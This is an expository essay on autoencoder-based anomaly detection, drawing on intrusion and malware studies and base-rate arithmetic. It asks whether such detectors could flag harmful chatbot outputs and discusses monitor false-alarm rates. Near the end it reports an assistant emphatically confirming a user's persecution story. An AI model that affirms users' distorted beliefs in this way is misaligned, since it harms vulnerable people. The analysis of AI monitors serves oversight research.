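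Harmful items may still tend to be more unusual than harmless ones. Rimmer and colleagues cite a study by Iglesias and colleagues that measured how far network attacks lie from other traffic. On average, attacks were further out than normal traffic, but the two distributions overlapped so strongly that a distance threshold would have missed many attacks or flagged much normal traffic.

### Suspecting the unusual or naming the forbidden

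Axelsson's two strategies for intrusion detection are anomaly detection, which starts from what is unusual, and policy detection, which starts from what someone has decided is undesirable. A policy also needs a default for anything its rules don't cover. The system can either allow whatever no rule forbids ("default permit") or refuse whatever no rule allows ("default deny").

A policy detector for the medical chatbot could compare every dose in a reply with a reference table. It would catch the tenfold dose however ordinary the wording was, and it would not flag a reply just for being in Faroese. But someone has to think of the rule first. Axelsson also warns that a rule may go off on harmless activity its designer did not know about, and that making the rule more general to cover more variants of an attack makes this more likely.

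Anomaly detection makes most sense against the threat that first motivated it, a masquerader using someone else's account. Axelsson notes that such detectors sometimes only try to tell one user from another, not to identify intrusions. If the account's behaviour changes because a different person is using it, detecting the change detects the offence. This argument doesn't apply to a chatbot's replies, because the same model produces the good and the bad ones.

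As early as 1988, researchers proposed combining the two strategies, and Rimmer and colleagues find that commercial products very rarely use anomaly detection alone.

### Outside the closed world

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known case against relying on anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning had succeeded commercially in product recommendation and in reading printed text, but network operators rarely used it to find anomalies. Sommer and Paxson argued that this was because machine learning is good at "finding activity that is similar to something previously seen", as quoted in *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022), and not at finding novel attacks. The title refers to the assumption that a learner can take examples of one class and treat everything else as the opposite class. This assumption is safe only if the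 examples cover the whole class, and no sample of normal traffic covers everything normal.

Sommer and Paxson's most important point for premise 2 is what they call the semantic gap. A detector reports that a connection deviates from the normal profile, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, what the attacker is after and what to do next. Some of this information isn't in the traffic. For example, file sharing may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a bank. Reconstruction error provides especially little of what the operator needs. An engineer can break it down by feature to see which values were reconstructed poorly, but not why they were unusual or whether it matters.

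They also argued that normal traffic varies far more than people expect. Even within one network, bandwidth use, connection length and the mix of applications can vary widely over periods from seconds to hours. Averages over longer periods are steadier, but a brief attack barely changes them. Twelve years later, Rimmer and colleagues similarly concluded that it is safest to assume no model can describe all benign behaviour.

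Both problems are worse in intrusion detection because errors do more harm there. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a spelling checker can correct many text-recognition mistakes. But every false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and one missed attack can compromise a whole organisation. Axelsson's arithmetic shows that, because attacks are rare, false alarms outnumber true ones even at low false positive rates.

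*Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* suggests in reply that methods developed since 2010 specifically for out-of-distribution inputs may help to identify attacks that exploit unknown flaws. It points out that manufacturers now use machine learning to find defects, for example on car assembly lines, where errors are also expensive. But defects are easier to find this way in a factory, because every part is supposed to match the same design, so a part that deviates from the norm is almost by definition defective. Network traffic and chatbot replies have no such shared design.

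Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to continue with machine learning, but recommended picking a narrow target and understanding the threat before choosing a method. Rimmer and colleagues likewise say designers should study the attacks they want to detect, even when the detector trains only on benign traffic.

### What the features record

If two items have the same features, they get the same score, even if one of them is harmful. For example, an Android messaging app and a piece of spyware may request the same permissions, such as reading contacts, receiving text messages and using the network. A detector that scores only permissions cannot tell them apart.

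API calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, show more of what an app does, but scores based on them can still rank a harmless app above malware. Suppose 1,000 features record whether an app makes each of 1,000 calls, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Malware hidden in a popular game adds five calls that the game never makes. If the autoencoder reconstructs the game perfectly and returns 0 for the five extra calls, the mean squared error is 5/1,000, or 0.005. On the same assumptions, the harmless video editor with 60 unfamiliar calls scores 0.06, twelve times as much. The formula gives equal weight to a call that sends messages to a premium-rate number and one that makes the phone vibrate.

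Features also determine how much activity the detector scores at once. Rimmer and colleagues point out that a single failed login is ordinary, while a long run of them suggests that someone is guessing passwords. Features that describe one login at a time can't show the difference.

Which points look unusual also depends on the scale of measurement. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a reversible change of features, which loses no information, can reverse the order in which points look unusual. For example, suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so that values near 0 are rare. If an engineer records $z = x^4$ instead, the density of $z$ is $1/(2x^2)$, and values near 1 look rare. The proof concerns density models, but reconstruction error depends on scale too. Finke and colleagues changed which jets their autoencoder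 could detect by taking the fourth root of each pixel's brightness, which is also reversible.

With text, the usual difficulty is that embeddings capture topic better than intent. In Xiao's benchmark, an autoencoder trained on news stories about company earnings and takeovers had an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting stories on other subjects. Autoencoders trained on positive film reviews had AUROCs of only 0.81 and 0.59 for detecting negative ones in two datasets. These figures are for the best of 33 embeddings on each dataset, and picking the best one requires labelled anomalies. For spam text messages, the best embedding gave an AUROC of 0.94, but GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, gave 0.31, which means the spam was usually easier to reconstruct than the genuine messages.

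Xiao also asked the language model Mistral to rate how abnormal each text in a smaller sample was. On the harder set of film reviews, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for an autoencoder on Mistral embeddings. On the news stories, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for Mistral's ratings. Xiao's explanation for the film review result is that a language model can recognise a negative opinion directly, while the embeddings of negative reviews do not occupy a clearly separate region.

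*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested anomaly detection on kinds of text that moderators want to catch. It combined eight embedding models with eight detectors, none of them an autoencoder. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.96 for email spam and 0.95 for false news about COVID, but 0.79 for false political statements, 0.64 for hate speech and 0.56 for offensive language. Spam often has strange spellings and links, and its embeddings formed compact clusters, while hateful and offensive posts were scattered among ordinary ones. Cao and colleagues add that detecting a falsehood may take outside knowledge, and that judging an offensive remark may take knowledge of the speaker's intent or the rest of the conversation. The method detected harmful text that was unusual in form, but was close to chance when the text looked ordinary and the harm was in its meaning.

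Better features would help, but they are hard to choose without knowing what to look for. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect images of dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537, because the training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. With larger models, keeping only the most useful directions among the features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the out-of-distribution images, and the directions that suited one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others.

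### The case for flagging the unusual anyway

Even so, supporters of benign-only training can defend the detector because it needs no examples of harm and may therefore catch kinds that nobody has listed. Rimmer and colleagues call a classifier trained on known attacks a closed-world approach because it assumes that no new type of attack will appear. *IDSForge* (2026), which presents a newer intrusion detector, gives the same reason for training only on benign traffic, but criticises existing detectors of this type for high false positive rates.

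This is a good argument because it changes the baseline for judging the detector. Rules and classifiers can handle known harms, but there is often no other detector for unlisted ones, so catching even a minority of them is useful.

A harmless item may still be worth reviewing if it is unusual. In Ruff and colleagues' terms, the video editor is a novelty, which is a reason to update the model. A company could learn from a handful of Faroese conversations that people rely on its chatbot in a language its safety tests have never covered. Some false positives from the malware tool CADE were also useful to analysts.

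But the argument supports showing an item to a person, not blocking it automatically. A chatbot that refused every unusual conversation would shut out Faroese speakers merely because there are few of them. Reviewers' time is also limited, and Rimmer and colleagues describe it as common knowledge that an anomaly flagged on a network is most probably a false alert. A new kind of harm also still has to look unusual to be detected, so benign-only training doesn't help with a new dangerous falsehood in ordinary prose.

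### When a flag is evidence of harm

A flag is evidence of harm if the detector flags a larger share of harmful outputs than of harmless ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless})} > 1$$

The ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, and the further it is above 1, the stronger the evidence of harm. It can be well above 1 only if the features record something that tends to accompany the harm, and the harm is rare enough in the training data that the autoencoder has not learned to reproduce it. Harmless but rare cases, such as new programs and uncommon languages, must also reach the threshold much less often than harmful ones.

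A flag can be much stronger evidence of one kind of harm than of another. Suppose a detector flags 2% of harmless replies, 90% of spam and 2% of dangerous falsehoods. A flag is then strong evidence of spam, which is flagged 45 times as often as harmless replies, but no evidence of a dangerous falsehood, which is flagged only as often as harmless replies.

An operator can estimate the denominator from normal data, but needs examples of the harm to estimate the numerator. There are no examples of a kind of harm that nobody has listed. Anyone who expects the detector to catch such a harm is judging that it will look unusual in the features already chosen.

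## How well autoencoders have detected malware and intrusions

That judgement has often been right on computer networks, at least in the laboratory. Two detectors from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, published in 2018, show how well an autoencoder can work there and what its designers had to add to it.

### Kitsune and N-BaIoT

Training a neural network on a network gateway is difficult because the gateway has little memory, millions of packets may pass through it in an hour, and nobody is there to label them. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, designed a detector for these conditions. For every packet, Kitsune computes statistics about recent traffic and groups those that tend to rise and fall together. Each group goes to its own small autoencoder, which outputs only its reconstruction error. A final autoencoder tries to reconstruct these errors, and its own reconstruction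 error is the anomaly score.

Kitsune therefore scores the pattern of errors as well as their size. Suppose two groups of statistics usually reconstruct badly at the same moments, for example when a camera restarts. If only one of the two errors rises, the final autoencoder reconstructs that unfamiliar combination badly, even if neither error is large. Small networks also need little computation. On a Raspberry Pi, a very basic computer, splitting one autoencoder into 35 raised the speed from about 1,000 packets a second to about 5,400.

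Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine recordings, eight from a network of surveillance cameras and one from a Wi-Fi network of household devices and PCs. The attacks included floods of traffic that disable a camera, fake video spliced into a live stream, and a physical wiretap. On the Wi-Fi network, they infected a security camera with Mirai, malware that recruits devices into a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under an attacker's control). On the camera recordings, Kitsune learned from the first million packets, which took between 8 and 33 minutes to arrive, and scored the rest. The Mirai recording has only about 764,000 packets in total, and there Kitsune trained on the first 52 minutes. It ranked packets better than two other methods that learn as the data arrive. It also had a lower equal error rate than a Gaussian mixture model on six of the nine recordings, although that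 model could go over its training data many times. (The equal error rate is the false positive rate at the threshold where it matches the share of attacks missed.)

The reported detection rates are for thresholds that give a false positive rate of either zero or 0.1% on the test traffic itself. Mirsky and colleagues present this as a measure of the detector's potential. An operator has to set the threshold before the attack, so detection rates in practice could be lower.

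*N-BaIoT* (Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues, 2018) covers an easier case, internet-connected devices that each do only a few things. The researchers infected nine commercial products, including doorbells, a thermostat and several cameras, with Mirai and a similar botnet called BASHLITE. Each device had its own autoencoder, trained on traffic from just after installation, when the device was presumably clean. The input for each packet was 23 statistics, such as packet sizes, packet counts and the time between arrivals, each computed over five time windows from a tenth of a second to a minute, for a total of 115 numbers.

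They set the threshold at the mean error on held-back normal traffic plus one standard deviation. This caught the attacks very reliably, but it also flagged about 5–7% of harmless packets. So they added a majority vote, which raised an alarm only if more than half of the packets in a moving window were over the threshold. For each device, they chose the shortest window that gave no false alarms on the held-back data. These windows ranged from 20 to 82 packets.

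With the vote, the system detected every attack, in 174 milliseconds on average. Its mean false positive rate was 0.7%, compared with 2.6% to 8.6% for three standard anomaly detectors that Meidan and colleagues tuned in the same way. If each packet had an independent 6% chance of a false alarm, a majority of 20 packets would almost never be false alarms. The rate was still 0.7%, so false alarms probably come in runs. This makes sense because the statistics for neighbouring packets cover largely the same traffic.

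Most devices had no false positives in the test. A baby monitor did worst, even though it had supplied the most training data. It also had the widest range of functions, including an intercom, motion and sound detection, and sensors for light, temperature and humidity. Across the nine devices, false positives rose with the variability of incoming traffic. Meidan and colleagues suggest that a company might refuse to connect devices whose traffic is too unpredictable to monitor. A general-purpose chatbot has a much wider range of functions than a baby monitor.

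The vote also depends on repetition. An infected doorbell sends a long stream of hostile packets, so waiting for a few dozen of them does little harm. A single harmful reply from a chatbot is not enough for a vote. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) replaces the vote with a statistical test that also accumulates evidence over successive observations, and evaluates it on seven of the nine N-BaIoT devices.

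### One record at a time

Results are weaker when the detector scores each record separately. In *From Patterns to Threats*, Ogunsusi (2023) tested an autoencoder on Edge-IIoTset, a collection of about 2.2 million records from a testbed of household and industrial sensors under fourteen kinds of attack. The autoencoder compressed 38 features to 6 and trained on 1.13 million normal records. Over five runs, it detected 73% of attack records on average, with a false positive rate of 1.1%, a precision of 0.96 and an AUROC of 0.88. Detection was this low even though Ogunsusi used labelled attacks to tune the threshold, choosing the value that gave the highest F1 on a validation set in which 27% of the records were attacks.

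The newer detector by Mohammed and colleagues also relies on the reconstruction error of a single record, after turning system logs into sentences and then into embeddings. Its data came from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which hired attackers broke into live systems. They split each system's log into up to five views, covering kernel events, programs run, parent processes, network connections and all of these combined. The autoencoder had an AUROC above 0.95 in 11 of the 23 combinations they tested, and they report that it outperformed an isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and principal component analysis overall. Principal component analysis came close on one of the better-organised collections.

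They built on APT-LLM, a 2025 detector that used the same pipeline with older language models. APT-LLM also beat conventional methods, but it was slow and hard to run in real time.

An AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of normal processes score higher than an attack. In the Linux log with 279,369 processes, that is about 14,000 normal processes. Mohammed and colleagues don't report a false positive rate or precision, so it isn't clear how many of these an analyst would have to look at.

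There is less evidence for program files. *Android Malware Detection Using Autoencoder* (2019) reports an accuracy of 96.8% and an F1 of 0.954 for separating malicious apps from harmless ones. These fell to 94.8% and 0.924 when only half of the data was used for training. But the study also plots accuracy on the training data, which would mean little if all of those apps were benign, so the training may have used labelled malware. The result is therefore weak evidence that a detector trained only on benign apps works.

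### CADE

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough malware study of the group, uses an autoencoder differently, running it alongside a classifier that sorts malware into known families. The classifier has to assign every sample to one of these families, so it mislabels anything from a new family, sometimes with high confidence. CADE looks for samples that belong to none of the known families.

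It trains on labelled samples from each family and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_i,x_j}\!\left[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\,\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second, the contrastive loss, is computed on pairs of samples. The distance between the codes of samples $i$ and $j$ is $d_{ij}$, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if the samples come from the same family and 1 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ weights the contrastive loss, and $m$ is the distance beyond which the loss no longer pushes samples from different families apart.

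Suppose $m$ is 10 and two samples have codes 4 apart. If they belong to the same family, they add $4^2 = 16$ to the bracket, and training pulls them together. If they belong to different families, they add $(10-4)^2 = 36$, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 10. Each family ends up as a tight cluster with space around it.

For a new sample, CADE measures the distance from its code to the centre of each family. Families differ in how tightly they cluster, so it doesn't use one cut-off for all of them. For family $i$, let $\tilde{d}_i$ be the median distance of its training samples from the centre, and let $\text{MAD}_i$ be the median absolute deviation, which is the median amount by which those distances differ from $\tilde{d}_i$, multiplied by a constant. A sample at distance $d_i$ then gets the score

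$$A_i = \frac{|d_i - \tilde{d}_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

CADE flags a sample if its lowest score over all families is above 3.5. If a family has a median distance of 2 and a deviation of 0.5, a sample at distance 4 scores 4 and is an outlier for that family. If the deviation were 1, the same sample would score 2 and count as a member. CADE ranks the flagged samples by their distance to the nearest centre, so that analysts see the strangest ones first.

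Yang and colleagues tested this on two datasets. From Drebin, a collection of Android malware, they took 3,317 samples from eight families. They held out each family in turn and split the remaining samples by date, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. From IDS2018, a network traffic dataset, they took harmless traffic and three kinds of attack, and held out each attack in turn. They compared their method with others, including Transcend, an earlier tool that checks how badly a sample fits a family compared with that family's own members.

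| Method | Drebin precision | Drebin detection rate | Drebin F1 | IDS2018 precision | IDS2018 detection rate | IDS2018 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Transcend | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Yang and colleagues gave the plain autoencoder in the first row the same distance rule as CADE, so it ranked samples by their position in the latent space. The difference between 0.72 and 0.96 therefore shows how much the contrastive loss improves ranking by latent distance. No row in the table tests reconstruction error.

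Unseen families were also very common in these tests, because the test set included every sample of the held-out family but only a fifth of the samples from the others. Based on the Drebin counts, the unseen family made up about 17% of the test set when it was FakeDoc, the smallest, and about 66% when it was FakeInstaller, the largest, with an average of about 38%. The supplement to *CADE* supports this average, since the original classifier's accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.62 once the unseen samples were in the test set. A similar fall implies about 44% for IDS2018. Precision would be lower for all three methods if new families were rarer.

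In the supplement, ranking Drebin samples by the classifier's own confidence gave an F1 of 0.91, better than both the plain autoencoder and Transcend, which are more elaborate methods. But the same ranking gave an F1 of only 0.56 on IDS2018.

CADE did worst on Drebin when FakeInstaller was the unseen family. By the time it had found every FakeInstaller sample, only 82% of the samples on its list were from that family. Many of the others came from GingerMaster and Plankton, two families it had trained on. Both families had many variants, and many of their samples appeared after the training data ended, so these later samples looked very different from the few in training. They count as false positives because their families were known, but Yang and colleagues point out that an analyst might still want to see them to learn how the malware was changing.

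The same thing happened on a larger scale with Windows malware. The security company Blue Hexagon provided 20,613 samples from 395 families, collected between August 2019 and February 2020. When CADE trained on the five largest families, it detected 161 of 165 new ones, with an F1 of 0.97. With fifteen training families, it detected 140 of 155, and the F1 fell to 0.87. Yang and colleagues found that the extra families added more variants that differed from their own family by more than some new families did, so an unfamiliar sample did not necessarily belong to a new family.

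CADE partly closes Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap. For each flagged sample, it looks for a small set of features that would bring the sample close to the nearest known family if their values were replaced with that family's. For one FakeDoc sample, it picked 42 features out of more than a thousand, many of them related to reading and sending text messages. FakeDoc makes money by signing its victims up to premium text services, so the list would have been useful to an analyst.

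These studies are weaker evidence for plain reconstruction error than their headline figures suggest. Ogunsusi's detector and the one for system logs use it alone, on single records. Kitsune uses it twice, and N-BaIoT's low false positive rate comes from the vote. CADE uses it only to train the codes, not to decide what to flag. CADE also needs a family label for every training sample. Its Drebin and Windows tests contained only malware, so they don't show whether it could tell malware from harmless programs. Two of the studies give a false positive rate for single items. It is 1.1% in one, which missed more than a quarter of attacks, and 5–7% in the other.

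### Too much malware, and malware from the future

All these figures come from experiments, and experiments can make a detector look better than it is. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) investigated this for Android malware classifiers, some with published F1 scores as high as 0.99. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and retested two prominent classifiers, MaMaDroid and the one published with the Drebin dataset. Both learn from labelled malware, so neither is an anomaly detector, but the faults were in how the classifiers had been tested.

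Pendlebury and colleagues use the term "spatial bias" for an unrealistic share of malware in the data. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware range from 6% to 19%, yet MaMaDroid's best published score came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on data with 90% malware and varied the share in the test set. Its F1 was 0.96 when the test set was 90% malware and 0.30 when it was 10%. The same classifier caught the same share of malware in both tests, so the drop in F1 came from the change in the mix of apps.

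Temporal bias occurs when a classifier trains on data newer than the data it is tested on. Researchers often use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts at random and tests on each part after training on the others. A random split puts apps from 2016 into the training data for a test on apps from 2014. Because malware comes in families of closely related programs, the training data usually includes a relative of the malware the classifier has to detect. Under cross-validation with 10% malware, the Drebin classifier had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

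A third fault arises when the harmless apps and the malware come from different periods. The classifier can then appear to recognise malware when it has only learned to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions available at the time.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules against these faults. All training data must be older than all test data, harmless and malicious test items must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must match the share in real use. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even regularly retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

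Spatial bias affects autoencoders in the same way. Ogunsusi's precision of 0.96 depends on attacks making up 27% of the test data. If they made up 1%, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 0.39. In the DARPA logs, attacks make up between 0.005% and 0.107% of processes, which is much closer to what a defender would face, but precision can't be calculated because the false positive rate is missing.

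Temporal bias still affects autoencoders trained only on benign data, because a random split lets them learn next year's normal data, though not next year's malware. New apps and habits then look familiar in the test, so the measured false positive rate is too low. Ogunsusi's split kept the proportions of normal and attack records equal but did not order the records by time. Kitsune, N-BaIoT and CADE all trained on earlier data than they tested on, but each Kitsune recording lasted at most about two hours, which left very little time for normal traffic to change.

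### A rival with one feature

Spatial and temporal bias are among the ten common mistakes that Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. The ten are unrepresentative samples, wrong labels, training on information that would not be available in practice, features that accidentally give away the answer, settings tuned on the test data, weak baselines, unsuitable measures, ignoring the base rate, testing only in the laboratory, and ignoring attackers who adapt. They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences, including *Kitsune*, and found at least three of the mistakes in every one. Unrepresentative samples affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and training on unavailable information affected 73%.

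They also surveyed the papers' authors. All 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the problems, and 92% said that laboratory-only testing was common in the field. A recent guide, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), still recommends the list, alongside an older set of rules for malware experiments, and says that reading both is "a better use of a week than any amount of additional tuning".

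One of their experiments shows how the source of benign training data can inflate a detector's results. Most harmless apps in a large public collection come from Google Play, while most of the apps that many virus scanners flag come from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues trained the Drebin classifier on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese stores, and it detected 96% of the malware. When they took the malware from Google Play too, it detected 85%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was Google Play's web address, so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from.

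An autoencoder trained only on harmless Google Play apps could produce the same mistake. Apps from a Chinese store would be out-of-distribution, and many would probably get high anomaly scores whether or not they were malicious. If all the malware in a test came from Chinese stores, these high scores would look like successful detection.

Arp and colleagues then returned to Kitsune's Mirai recording, which covers 119 minutes of traffic. They noticed that the number of packets changed sharply when the attack began, after 74 minutes. A detector would hardly need a neural network to notice this change. All harmless activity also seemed to stop at the same moment, even though a dozen devices were on the network, so the researchers suspect that the recording may have combined separate observations.

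So they tried one of the simplest outlier tests, the boxplot rule, on a single feature, the number of packets in a sliding ten-second window. The rule finds the range that holds the middle half of the values in clean traffic and flags anything more than 1.5 times that range's width above or below it. Kitsune, by comparison, computes 115 features for every packet and runs them through thirteen autoencoders.

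| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Detection rate at no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Boxplot rule on packet counts | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Kitsune's own numbers are good, but the boxplot result shows that the recording can't support the conclusion that the autoencoders had learned what normal traffic looks like and recognised Mirai as something else. Anything sensitive to the volume of traffic would have done well on it. Mirsky and colleagues compared Kitsune with Suricata, a signature-matching system that they set up with 13,465 rules, and with several general anomaly detectors that received the same features as Kitsune, but not with anything as simple as a packet count.

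The same doubt applies to N-BaIoT. Its attacks were mostly floods and scans, which also send packets at unusual rates, and its three baselines used the same 115 features as the autoencoders. Ogunsusi compared the autoencoder only with a simpler autoencoder. Arp and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison because it gives little evidence of whether the method is worth using.

Arp and colleagues re-tested only the Mirai recording. They don't conclude that the boxplot rule would catch Mirai in the wild, where an infection would probably be a tiny share of the traffic, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks. In the wiretap recording, for example, the attacker's device sat on the cable and passed the traffic along, which would change the timing of packets more than their number. A packet count might well miss this sort of attack, and Kitsune's extra features could help detect it.

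## Rare harms and the number of false alarms

Many of the test sets in these malware and network studies contained a far higher proportion of attacks than a real network would. Premise 3, that most alerts are true, has to hold at the much lower base rates of real use, so it is harder to satisfy than scoring well on those test sets.

Let $b$ be the base rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate. Of all monitored items, a share $bD$ is harmful and flagged, and a share $(1-b)F$ is harmless and flagged. Alert precision is the harmful part of all flagged items:

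$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}$$

This is Bayes' theorem. Dividing the true alerts by the false ones gives a version that is easier to work with:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{D}{F}$$

The ratio $D/F$ measures how strongly a flag points to harm. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, $D/F$ has to be about 100,000 for half of the flags to be correct. Raising the detection rate $D$ from 0.5 to a perfect 1 only doubles the ratio, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from a lower $F$.

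### Axelsson's calculation

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson used the example of a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers generate 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate of intrusive records is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

Suppose the detector catches all 20 intrusive records and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It then also flags about 10 harmless records, so two thirds of its alerts are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 0.7, it flags 14 intrusive records and the same 10 harmless ones, so 58% of its alerts are true. But with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it flags about 1,000 harmless records, and only about 2% of its alerts are true even if it catches all 20 intrusive ones.

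Axelsson also grouped the records in blocks of ten, giving 100,000 events a day. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, that produces about 100 false alarms a day. The site's one security officer might just have time to check every alarm, but only two in 102 would be real. No experiments had measured how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

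The detectors of the time mostly produced too many false alarms. Two anomaly detectors from a 1993 study had false positive rates at least ten times higher than the site could accept. One detector that modelled system calls came close to the target, although Axelsson warned that the result was hard to generalise. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is.

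### Ten million outputs a day

AI services can be much larger than Axelsson's site. Suppose a company's system produces 10 million outputs a day, 100 of them harmful, and the detector catches 90 of those 100.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
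| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing the alerts in the top row takes more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts, while the bottom row needs only two people.

The network detectors with published false positive rates belong near the top of the table. Ogunsusi's detector flagged 1.1% of harmless records. N-BaIoT's rate was 0.7% even after its majority vote. That rate would produce about 70,000 false alerts a day here, and it would have to be about 700 times lower for about half of the alerts to be true.

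### Scores that hide the difference

AUROC can rank detectors in the wrong order for this purpose. For example, detector A might give every harmful output a score that exactly 1% of harmless outputs exceed. Its AUROC is 0.99, but no threshold catches any harmful outputs without also flagging 1% of the harmless ones, or 100,000 a day. Detector B scores 90% of harmful outputs above every harmless one and ranks the other 10% randomly among the harmless outputs. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.95, but with the right threshold it catches 90 harmful outputs a day with no false alarms.

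AUROC averages the detection rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but the company can use only the far left of the ROC curve. Rates below 0.001% take up one hundred-thousandth of the curve's width. Axelsson cut off the horizontal axes of two ROC plots at 5% and 0.01% because the useful region would have been too small to see at full scale. The detection rate at a false positive rate the company can tolerate is more informative than AUROC.

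F1 on balanced data almost completely hides the difference. On a test set that is half harmful, a detector with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1% has an F1 of 0.942. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001% raises the F1 only to 0.947. In the hypothetical service, the same two detectors would have F1 scores of 0.002 and 0.62. This is the spatial bias that *TESSERACT* found in malware research, at a far lower base rate. It also affects thresholds, because the threshold with the best F1 on a mixed validation set suits that set's mix of harmful and harmless examples. This is also a concern for agent monitors such as *Trajectory Guard*.

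### How much data it takes to measure a low rate

A small test can't confirm a false positive rate of 0.001%. If a detector flags none of $n$ independent harmless outputs, the 95% upper limit on its true false positive rate $F$ is about $3/n$, because $(1-F)^n$ falls to 0.05 when $F$ is about $3/n$. Ruling out rates above 0.001% therefore takes about 300,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm. A test with no false alarms on 10,000 harmless outputs rules out only rates above about 0.03%, and a rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 false alarms a day in the hypothetical service.

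Estimating the false alarm rate takes even more data. Measuring a rate of 0.001% to within about 20% requires roughly 100 false alarms, which takes about 10 million outputs, or a full day of traffic.

The same limit applies to setting the threshold. An engineer with 10,000 held-back normal scores can't locate the level that only one in 100,000 would exceed. The strictest threshold those scores support is the highest of them, and on average about one in 10,000 new harmless outputs will exceed it, which means 1,000 false alarms a day.

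A company with live traffic can estimate $F$ more easily than an outside researcher can, because nearly all of its traffic is harmless and it only has to read the outputs that the detector flags. Estimating $D$ is much harder, because the harmful outputs that the detector missed are among the ten million it didn't flag. The estimate of $F$ also assumes that the outputs are independent, and a thousand replies to one eccentric user are much weaker evidence than a thousand replies to different people. Even a good estimate goes out of date, because false alarms can become more common as use changes.

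### How rare the harms are

Developers have published some measured base rates, mostly for sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates for three kinds of them.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of messages | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% |
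| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% |

The suicide figures in the two columns have slightly different definitions, since the one for messages includes implicit signs and the one for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

These are base rates of distressed users, so they are rough upper limits on the rate of harmful replies to such users, because ChatGPT answers many of their messages well. OpenAI reports that its updated model met its standards in 91% to 97% of deliberately difficult test conversations, and says that the error rates there are not representative of ordinary traffic. A detector of bad replies to people with signs of psychosis would therefore have to find something rarer than one message in 10,000.

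In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or with values and actions that are not really their own. The most common severe risk was distortion of the user's view of reality, for example when the assistant emphatically confirmed a story of persecution. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability more often, in about one conversation in 300.

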